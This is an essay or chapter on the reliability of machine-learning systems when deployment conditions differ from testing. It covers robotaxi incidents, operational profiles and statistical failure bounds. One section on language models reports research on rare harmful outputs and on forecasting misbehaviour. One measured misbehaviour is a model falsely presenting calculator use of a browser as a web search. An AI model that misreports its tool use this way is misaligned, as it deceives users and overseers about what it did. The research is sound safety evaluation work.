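Designers can remove some of these weaknesses once they know about them. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) presents a robot model made to work with differently placed cameras. Moving the cameras lowered its success rate by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for π0.5, a strong general-purpose model. Yet π0.5 is very stable in other respects. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lighting changes lowered its success rate by only 0.8 points, while the paper's own model succeeded on just 9.8% of tasks after camera changes. Different conditions affect each model, so none is robust or fragile in general.

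### Rates that carried over

Some rates measured on public roads have been much steadier. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) examines how road-test conditions change over time, such as when routes contain more U-turns or large vehicles cut in more often. It reweights the results of one period to match the mix of situations in another. The first period's reweighted results came within 1% of those measured in two later periods. Unless several changes cancelled out, the rates within each kind of situation must have stayed nearly constant.

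Waymo's rate of injury crashes differs little between cities, which also suggests that an error rate can hold when conditions change. But Waymo chooses which cities to enter, so this is weaker evidence about a city very unlike the others. Small samples can also make a rate seem to change. IIHS found that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers in Austin but 71% less often in Los Angeles. The Austin sample was small, and in Waymo's longer record, Austin has the lowest rate of injury crashes.

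Insurers can estimate the risk in a city by combining its own record with what they know from elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to Waymo's crashes in four cities. Each city's own record received a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46, and the rest of the estimate came from the other cities. This predicted crashes much better than treating every city separately. The method is also designed to give more weight to similar cities, judged by features such as their roads and how many people walk, but showing that this helps would require data from about twelve cities. The method treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk.

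### Small changes in use and large changes in failure

Statisticians who defend failure rates for software are strict about changes in conditions. Ladkin (2015), who credits discussions with Littlewood, insists in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that past and future inputs must have the same distribution. In one of his examples, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its safety-critical job. The supplier's records do not include that combination. A customer whose inputs otherwise match the records, but occasionally include it, will have failures that the records gave no reason to expect. A related chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, explains that programs have many sharp choice points, so engineers cannot change the operational profile "a little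 bit" and assume that behaviour will change only a little.

The warning is most serious for very reliable software. A program fails on a fixed set of inputs, so if the probabilities that two profiles give to any set of inputs differ by at most δ, the program's failure probabilities under those profiles also differ by at most δ. If the maintenance combination arrives once in 10,000 operations and causes only that operation to fail, the failure rate rises by 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times the permitted rate for software that may fail only once in 10 million operations. For a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 at night, the same rise would increase the error rate only from 1% to 1.01%.

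However, this argument helps only when few inputs change. If a city's street lamps are slightly dimmer, every night-time image changes slightly, so δ may be close to 1 and the argument sets no useful limit. The error rate then depends on how smoothly the model responds to small changes.

Learned detectors may respond to changing conditions more smoothly than ordinary programs, at least on average. A program with a rule for a certain light level may change its behaviour for every image at that level, but a detector has no single threshold of this kind. It may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk and one in a white coat only in near darkness, so the share of missed pedestrians rises gradually as the light fades.

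*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a vehicle detector's performance does not jump unpredictably when weather or light changes slightly. The researchers added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 7,481 street photographs at nine strengths, and set a minimum score for detectors that reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms. When three conditions varied, they measured a detector on 64 of the 729 combinations and used a statistical model to predict whether it would reach the minimum score on others. They measured fewer combinations when only one or two conditions varied. Of 9,120 predictions for strengths between the nine levels, 23 were wrong.

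The predictions were much worse for individual scenes. For a new image from a known route, Li and colleagues predicted correctly in 77.76% of weather conditions before any test on that image, and in 81.95% after four tests. An average over thousands of images can change smoothly even though the result for each image changes abruptly. Deliberate attacks exploit these abrupt changes. According to the National Academies, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on a standard benchmark of slightly altered images. An average can also fall steeply when a change affects every input in the same way, as it did for the robot that failed after its camera was turned 13 degrees.

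Smoothness in one detector also gives little information about another. When Li and colleagues used one detector's results to predict where a different one would reach the minimum score, the share of wrong predictions rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. In fairly thick fog and the deepest darkness, only the detector that scored best on clear images, out of the three tested, fell below the minimum. So a company that replaces its detector cannot assume that the old error rates in bad weather still apply, even if the new detector does better on a clear day.

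## How often each situation occurs in deployment

Even if engineers knew the exact error rate in every context, and those rates never changed, they would still need to know the vehicle's exposure to calculate a hazard rate. In the hazard-rate formula, exposure consists of the number of encounters per hour and the share *p*(*c*) of them that occurs in each context.

Suppose the city vehicle's engineers expect the mix of contexts used earlier, with 1% of encounters on rainy nights. The company then runs the vehicle mainly around bars and theatres in a wet climate, and the mix turns out differently:

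| Context | *e*(*c*) | Expected share | Expected contribution | Actual share | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| Night | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Rainy night | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.0023 | 1.00 | 0.0086 |

The average error rate is now 0.0086, nearly four times the tested figure, although the model and its error rate in each context are unchanged. With two encounters an hour and *q* still at 0.1, the vehicle has a hazard about every 580 hours instead of every 2,200. If the busier streets also raise the number of encounters to six an hour, it has a hazard about every 190 hours.

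An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. Engineers who know the three error rates but not how often each situation occurs can therefore still say that the average error rate lies between 0.001 and 0.05. Those bounds differ by a factor of 50, and engineers can narrow them only by learning something about those frequencies.

### Estimating an operational profile

Software testers faced this problem long before machine learning. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, describes three ways to specify an operational profile when there are too many possible inputs to list. Testers can use a mathematical function, such as a normal distribution for the weights of manufactured parts. They can divide the inputs into groups and give each group a probability, as the braking example does. Or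 they can leave the probabilities unstated and use a process that produces inputs in the right proportions, such as a simulator or a recording of real use.

Estimating how often each situation occurs need not take much effort. Strigini and Littlewood cite an estimate by John Musa, who worked on software reliability at Bell Labs, that it takes about two person-months for an 18-month project with ten developers. Use also tends to be concentrated in a small share of operations. In one of Musa's systems, 20% of the operations accounted for 90% of the use.

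Testers need to know how often conditions occur together, not just how often each occurs separately. Suppose 45% of a hospital's patients are male and 10% are pregnant. Testers who multiplied the two figures would make 4.5% of their test patients pregnant men. Similarly, if it rains on one night in ten but people stay indoors when it does, fewer than a tenth of night-time encounters happen in the rain.

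Where there are no records, testers have to ask experts. Strigini and Littlewood think this can work for industrial plant, whose engineers know a good deal about how often each function will be needed. They are less hopeful about systems that people use directly. Estimates made before these systems are released are often inaccurate, because users find unforeseen uses for the new functions. Adding one feature can also change how often people use the others.

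Recordings of real use avoid guesswork, but they come from an older system. A new controller may steer a plant into states that the old one never reached, and a vehicle that brakes earlier than human drivers will meet different situations from those in the drivers' dashcam footage. The recordings may also include too few of the events that matter. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a shutdown system for a plant where the conditions for a shutdown have occurred only ten times.

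A large log can contain little information about rare conditions. A thousand vehicles in one city, each on the road for ten hours a day, have 600,000 encounters in a month. But the vehicles share the same weather, so the log contains only 30 observations of whether it rains at night, one for each night. If it rains on one night in ten, independently of the other nights, the log has a 4% chance of containing no rainy night. The chance is much higher in a dry season.

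Ladkin's requirement that past and future inputs have the same distribution can be very hard to meet. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who has a record of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a critical task. The client has to treat everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown as one input. A sequence that long is very unlikely to recur exactly, so the record is almost useless as a basis for statistics.

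Testers treat many different inputs as equivalent. Strigini and Littlewood describe how testers of a telephone exchange might assume that the local area code doesn't affect failures, so that a few profiles can represent many towns. Such assumptions can be wrong even when the developers know their program well. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. It is even harder to tell from a learned detector's design which differences between two cities will matter.

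Zhao and colleagues estimated the profile directly from the images a camera collects, without naming any contexts. They used kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills together. The result depends heavily on the width of the hills. For points in a square, the best width was 0.2, which is fifty times the width of one of their cells, so the estimate would blur a small cluster of heavily used inputs into its surroundings.

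The method also needs far more data as the number of dimensions *d* grows. Under the usual conditions, the squared error of the best such estimate shrinks with the number of examples *n* in proportion to *n*<sup>−4/(4+*d*)</sup>. Reducing the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many examples in two dimensions, but 100,000 times as many in the 16 dimensions to which Zhao and colleagues compressed their photographs. Engineers will usually do better to count how often a few contexts occur, using a clock and a rain sensor to recognise them. The counts will understate how often dangerous contexts occur, because a vehicle does not record an encounter with a pedestrian it fails to detect, but the effect is small at a miss rate of 5%.

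### Failure bounds under a different profile

Engineers who can't predict the profile can ask how high the failure probability could be under a different one. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, answer this for a system that has passed all its tests. Their main example is nuclear protection software, which must respond to many kinds of plant incident, some very rare.

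Suppose testers run *n*<sub>i</sub> tests in context *i* and see no failures. If the system fails in that context with probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, the chance of passing every test is at most exp(−Σ *n*<sub>i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub>). For 95% confidence, the testers rule out any set of failure probabilities that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of passing. The remaining sets all satisfy

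Σ *n*<sub>i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3.

The failure probability in use is Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub>, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of use in context *i*. It is largest when all the failures are in the context with the most use per test, which gives the bound

failure probability in use ≤ 3 × the largest value of *p*<sub>i</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>.

A better pedestrian detector might complete 3,000 test encounters without a miss, 2,700 of them by day, 270 at night and 30 on rainy nights. If the vehicle meets the same mix in use, *p*<sub>i</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub> is 1/3,000 in every context and the bound is 0.001, which agrees with the 3/*p* rule. If the real mix is 60% by day, 30% at night and 10% on rainy nights, the largest ratio is 0.1/30, for rainy nights, and the bound rises to 0.01.

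The tenfold increase reflects a lack of evidence, not necessarily a worse detector. To get the higher bound, the engineers have to assume that the detector makes errors only on rainy nights. They would get the same result if they kept only 300 of their 3,000 tests to match the new mix: all 30 rainy nights, 90 of the dry nights and 180 of the days.

Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme example, in which testers devote only 6 of 3,000 tests to a rare class of demand. If that class rises from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the exact bound increases 40-fold, from 0.001 to 0.04, and the simple formula gives 0.051. They also show that an earlier formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger dangerously underestimates the bound in this example, giving 0.002 instead of 0.04.

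Relatively few extra tests in the rare contexts can protect the bound against a change in the mix. With 630 more encounters on dry nights and 270 more on rainy ones, all without a miss, the detector would keep its bound of 0.001 under both mixes. If the engineers knew nothing about the future mix, they would need 3,000 successes in each context, or 9,000 altogether. That guarantee does not depend on *p*(*c*). Similarly, analysts using STPA keep an unsafe control action on the list however rarely its context occurs. This much testing is feasible with three contexts, but a thousand contexts would require 3 million tests.

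Related methods use the structure of a program. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a bound according to how often each segment of code runs in the new conditions, and *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) builds one from failure-free tests of a system's components. Counting how often code runs probably helps little with a neural network, because the network does the same arithmetic on a picture of a rainy night as on a picture of a sunny street. The bound based on contexts does apply to a network if the error rate within each context stays the same and the contexts cover everything the vehicle meets.

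### Deployment that changes its own exposure

Using a system can also change its profile. If the city vehicle proves reliable, passengers will book it for journeys they would once have avoided, including late and wet ones, and the company will want to send it to harder districts. Both will be relying on evidence of safety that came from easier journeys.

Hazards can increase after the model improves. Suppose engineers halve the error rate on rainy nights, from 0.05 to 0.025, and the company responds by letting rainy nights grow from 1% of encounters to 10%. The contribution of rainy nights to the average error rate rises fivefold, from 0.0005 to 0.0025. Passengers may still be better off than with human drivers, but an engineer using the old profile would have predicted fewer misses.

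More hazards occur as a fleet grows, although the risk of each encounter stays the same. At one hazard per 2,200 hours of driving, ten vehicles each driving ten hours a day would have one about every three weeks, and ten thousand would have about 45 a day.

Confidence based on experience depends on how the system is used staying much the same. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) studies how a good record with autonomous vehicles can justify further operation. Its basic model treats each demand on the vehicle, which could be a whole trip, as an independent trial with the same probability of a mishap. A company that accepted harder trips after each good month would break that assumption, and its record would overstate how safe the next month would be.

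### Language models and deployment at scale

Exposure is hardest to predict for language models, because their users can type anything and there is usually no operational design domain to limit the inputs. The most popular models also answer billions of queries a day. Even at a million queries a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day.

Repetition alone can bring out behaviour that a single test would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful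 answer by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one wording is a poor guide to what real users will see.

The failure rate of a very accurate model also depends on how it is used. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability (2026)* examined models that answer simple arithmetic word problems correctly more than 99.9% of the time, and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures. A user whose work consisted of such inputs would see a much higher failure rate than the average.

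One response is to choose a distribution of prompts and calculate the probability of rare failures under it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a fixed random process and estimate how often a model produces, for instance, extremely long output. Every model gets the same test, but the results varied substantially with the choice of process, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

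### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mainly at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at a scale they had not tested. A query may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has never yet done so. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability and study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

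Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. This tenfold step in rarity shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same proportion. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10<sup>−1.8</sup>, or 0.017. Jones and colleagues make this extrapolation by converting each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. The assumption of a constant proportion comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

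The test of the forecasts used 100,000 queries, written by a language model, about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some of the misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

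These results show that some prediction is possible even when encounters far outnumber tests. They do not address a change in the mix of queries, because the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may use a more capable model in new settings.

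Extrapolation can fail even when the distribution stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a rare kind of prompt may be much riskier than the common kinds. If it makes up one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none, and a line fitted to the other prompts cannot predict its effect.

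Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest risk scores follow a straight line, while discouraging any change that would make it riskier. In two artificial tasks, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut it by a factor of about three. The approach will appeal to engineers who prefer to design systems to be predictable, but it only helps with kinds of input included in the training.

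### Forecasts from past conversations

A company whose older product is already in use can get better exposure data from that use than from any set of invented queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with its current model, removes the last answer, and has the next model write a new one. The share of new answers that are bad is a forecast of the rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

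The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues also worked out how much of the error came from changes in what people asked. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2, then compared these answers with the ones it gave in conversations begun with GPT-5.4. The rate of each misbehaviour differed between the two sets by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the large errors, including the one for the calculator habit, came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. These results are good evidence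 that exposure changes only moderately between successive versions of a popular chatbot.

Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were still informative. They missed by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. However, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next. Changes in how people used the models may explain part of that variation, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during the same periods.

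The ChatGPT forecasts left out business customers and outside developers, so they are weaker evidence about those groups. OpenAI's coding agent needed a separate experiment because its actions depend on files and tools outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When GPT-5.4 redid the last turn of its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This supports the simulation but does not test how the rates would change if use of the agent changed.

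Williams and colleagues also warn against applying the ChatGPT results to a model that suddenly gains a new ability, since old conversations will not contain the requests people make once they learn of it. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Measuring exposure later and doing without it before

Statisticians can treat exposure as an unknown quantity to estimate. Before release, nobody knows exactly how often each situation will occur, but engineers can later count a fleet's encounters and recalculate the hazard rate without repeating any tests. Strigini and Littlewood recommend this kind of reweighting when a system moves to a new environment and its failure rate in each mode of operation stays the same. On this reading, the revised figure of 0.0086 in the braking example is the kind of correction any measurement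 may need.

An engineer who sides with Leveson can reply that the correction comes too late. The company has to decide whether to add a second sensor or lower the speed limit before the vehicle is on the road, when the calculation still gives 0.0023. If the company leaves the sensor out because of that figure, the calculation has done the harm Leveson warned of, and passengers on the first rainy nights are put at risk while the company finds the correct figure.

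Past use of an established chatbot or taxi service is a reasonable forecast of how people will use a new version, so it is possible to estimate exposure before release. Leveson's doubt about such estimates is justified when there is no comparable past use, as with the first vehicle in a new kind of city or a model with a new ability. Experts can suggest a profile in these cases, but they have a poor record with systems that people use directly, and nobody can check their figures until the system is in use.

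Even then, engineers can bound the failure rate for a range of profiles, as Bishop and Povyakalo do, and add tests where the bound is weakest. They can also control exposure. A company that runs its vehicles only by day reduces the shares of night and rainy-night encounters to zero, and with the invented figures it has a hazard about every 5,000 hours. It can count pedestrians at night with safety drivers at the wheel, then extend its hours once it has enough tests for the mix of encounters it finds. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has much less control over what people ask, but it can still decide how many of them get a new model in the first week.

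## Contexts that nobody listed

Engineers can know error rates and exposure only for the contexts they have listed. The hazard-rate formula adds one term for each listed context, so an unlisted context contributes nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. STPA has a similar difficulty, because analysts can't identify an action as unsafe in a context they haven't thought of.

### What a random sample includes

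Suppose the city vehicle's detector never recognises a person crouching in the road, perhaps to pick up a dropped phone, and that one encounter in 1,000 is of this kind. Engineers who record encounters at random from ordinary service and count the misses don't need to know that crouching matters. Crouching people appear in their sample as often as they do on the street, so on average the measured error rate includes them:

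0.999 × 0.0023 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0033.

With two encounters an hour and *q* at 0.1, the vehicle has a hazard about every 1,500 hours instead of every 2,200.

A list of contexts can look complete and still leave out situations that matter. Engineers who build up the rate from a list of day, night and rainy night will get 0.0023 if everyone in their tests is standing or walking. Every encounter falls under day or night, including one with a person crouching at noon, but the daytime tests include nobody crouching.

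A random sample can also miss the problem. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of containing no crouching person. If it contains one, the engineers will see perhaps three misses instead of two. That difference is too small to notice in the total, so they would have to look at the recording of each miss. By the 3/*p* rule, they need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of including the context, and 3 million for a context that occurs once in a million encounters.

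### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate how much is missing from a list without knowing what is missing. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. If *n* observations include *n*<sub>1</sub> kinds of thing that appeared exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is about

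*n*<sub>1</sub> / *n*.

Suppose reviewers watch recordings of 10,000 randomly chosen encounters and label each by the pedestrian's behaviour. They find 60 kinds, 12 of which occur only once. The chance that the next pedestrian does something not yet on the list is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.0012. Even if the detector fails on every new kind, the average error rate rises only from 0.0023 to about 0.0035, so the engineers have a rough upper limit on the effect of the missing contexts without having to identify them.

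To see why this works, imagine removing one encounter at random from the sample. Its kind is absent from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 12 that occurred once, which has a probability of 12/10,000. The next encounter on the street comes from the same distribution as the removed one, so its chance of being new is about the same. In symbols, a kind with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Adding these up and dividing by *n* gives the average value of the estimate,

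Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>,

and this is also the probability that a draw is of a kind absent from *n* − 1 earlier draws.

The argument assumes that every encounter is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The National Academies write that the theory built on this assumption breaks down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications. If a company starts renting out a new kind of scooter next month, no sample from this month can include it. New situations can also arrive together. The log of a month without a power failure may contain hardly any dark traffic lights, but a power failure can produce thousands in a single evening.

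The estimate also depends on how the reviewers label what they see. If they record everyone on foot as "pedestrian", no kind will occur only once, and they will estimate that nothing is missing. If they describe each person in enough detail, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, but the engineers are trying to find differences that nobody thought relevant.

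### New things inside the operational design domain

The National Academies describe many of the places where people want to use machine learning as open worlds, where any system will meet new kinds of objects or events. They stress that this happens even in the conditions engineers designed the system for. If a company runs its vehicles only by day in one district, they avoid night-time pedestrians but may still meet a new kind of scooter. The National Academies conclude that such systems must detect novelties and that engineers must keep extending the systems to handle them.

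Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, reaches a similar view in his slides for a talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025). He adopts Leveson's account of safety as a control problem and counts novelty in the environment as one of the disturbances. His controller includes the organisations that build, operate and regulate the system, which must notice each disturbance and compensate for it. He still considers probabilities suitable for known hazards, and the slides explain how to estimate the risk of harm by simulation. For unknown hazards, he recommends watching for anomalies and near misses during operation and continuing to redesign the system in response.

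Dietterich's methods for known hazards include searching for failures in simulation before they happen in traffic. AdvSim, for example, takes a recorded traffic scene and alters the movements of other vehicles to make the scene as difficult as possible for a learned driver. This increased collisions by 376%. Such a search can find combinations of movements that nobody would have written down, but it is limited to what the simulator can vary. Dietterich also notes that the collision rate in these scenes is much higher than in normal driving, so engineers can't use it directly in the hazard-rate formula.

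### Why novelty detectors miss some novelties

Engineers would not need a complete list of contexts if the vehicle could detect unfamiliar inputs and slow down. A novelty detector is designed to identify such inputs by comparing each new input with the training examples, either by measuring the distance to the nearest example or by estimating how common similar inputs were in training. Neither method works well on raw pixels, so the detector usually compares features learned by a neural network.

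Those features can miss what makes an input new. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only what it needs for its training task. Suppose a network has to distinguish pedestrians from litter bins, and every pedestrian in its training data is standing. Height alone is enough for the task, so the network may represent little else. A crouching person then gets almost the same internal representation as a litter bin, so the novelty detector finds a close match among the training examples and raises no alarm. The National Academies describe such an input as differing along a direction that did not vary in the training data.

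Dietterich's slides report an experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. He and a colleague trained a network on six of the classes and then gave it pictures from the other four. The network represented each picture as a point in a 384-dimensional space. Pictures from the six known classes lay away from the centre, while most of the unfamiliar ones stayed near it, and a detector can use that difference. But many unfamiliar pictures fell inside the clusters of known ones, where a detector cannot tell from the representation that they are new.

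Developers respond by training on as much varied data as they can find and adding artificial changes such as rotations and simulated snow. Dietterich reports major improvements from this approach. A network trained on enough variety may be able to distinguish an object absent from its training data, such as a Onewheel (an electric board with a single wheel), from the objects it was trained on. However, he writes that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty, and the National Academies agree that no training set is certain to include every kind of variation that will matter.

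To add a novelty detector's failure rate to the calculation, engineers could hold back some unusual objects from training and count how many the detector misses. The National Academies point out that the result is valid only if these objects are representative of future novelties, which nobody can check before deployment. Also, once engineers have collected examples of a novel object, they will usually want to train on them, and the object is then no longer novel. The measured rate therefore has the same weakness as the list of contexts, because it covers only the novelties somebody thought of.

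Near misses can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone, but a system may not detect them. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car's records show a separation of more than two metres. To count this as a near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

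### The San Francisco power failure

Robotaxi companies have met unexpected situations on public roads, and readers can use their filings to ask what would have revealed each problem beforehand. Hindsight makes the answers less reliable, because a context is easy to name once something has gone wrong in it. Companies also seldom publish the contexts that their engineers listed in time. A case can therefore show that a method could have found a problem, but not that a team using the method would have found it.

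On 20 December 2025, a power failure affecting nearly a third of San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for help at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service.

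Waymo's engineers had listed dark traffic lights. They had introduced the confirmation requests during early deployment, and the procedure had worked in smaller power failures. They had not prepared for a large fleet meeting dark signals across a city at once.

An error rate per signal would not have revealed this, because a car that stops and asks for help has made no error. The delay depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose 50 assistants each answer one request a minute. If 40 requests arrive every minute, the cars hardly wait. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 12 minutes. The cars could ask for help at the same share of signals in both cases.

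STPA could have revealed the problem, since the control structure includes the remote assistants and one of the four types of unsafe control action is an action that comes too late. An analyst could have written that an assistant confirms too late while a car is waiting at a junction, and then looked for causes, such as too many requests. But an analyst who drew one car and one assistant might never have thought of a queue. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this may be hard to resolve if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. The analyst would have needed to model the fleet and ask how many cars might call at once, and simple arithmetic would then have been enough to find the problem.

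### Stopped school buses and a flooded road

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. No company could have overlooked this context, because drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. Waymo's software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. The feature predated the release but caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

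STPA analysts could easily have listed the unsafe control action, which is to drive on while a school bus has its stop arm out. The cause would have been harder to find. A rule to wait for the bus can conflict with a rule to avoid blocking it, and the fourth step of STPA is meant to find such conflicts. But the analysts would have had to repeat that step for a change in prediction that did not seem to concern school buses. A careful team could plausibly have found the conflict, but that is far from certain.

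A test could have missed the behaviour. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Police issued 12 citations linked to the behaviour in about seven weeks. If the cars had 2,000 encounters a week, that is roughly one citation per 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because police don't see every one. At a rate of one in 1,200, a test of 1,000 encounters would have had a 43% chance of finding no violations.

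After release, a rate did help to reveal the problem. Waymo identified the first known case, of 22 September, by monitoring its cars on the road. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in how often cars passed stopped school buses. They could do this because they were counting events in a particular context. Waymo's overall crash rate would not have revealed the problem, since the behaviour caused no collisions.

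Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent the company a week later, mentions 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district and the district's request that Waymo stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

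At least one later incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

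The unsafe control action was the same as before, but this time a person had given the car wrong information. This is a good reason to describe the context and the cause separately, as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Engineers who define the problem as a conflict between two rules can consider it solved once they correct the rules, while engineers who define it as driving past a stopped school bus still have to look for other causes. Investigators have not yet established the causes of most of the later incidents, so it is unclear how many involved remote assistants.

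A car can also recognise a danger and respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross. Testing the whole car in floods on faster roads would have shown the problem, but a test of the detector would have counted these cases as successes. An STPA analyst could also have listed driving into deep water as an unsafe control action without knowing how the software worked.

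### The Cruise crash

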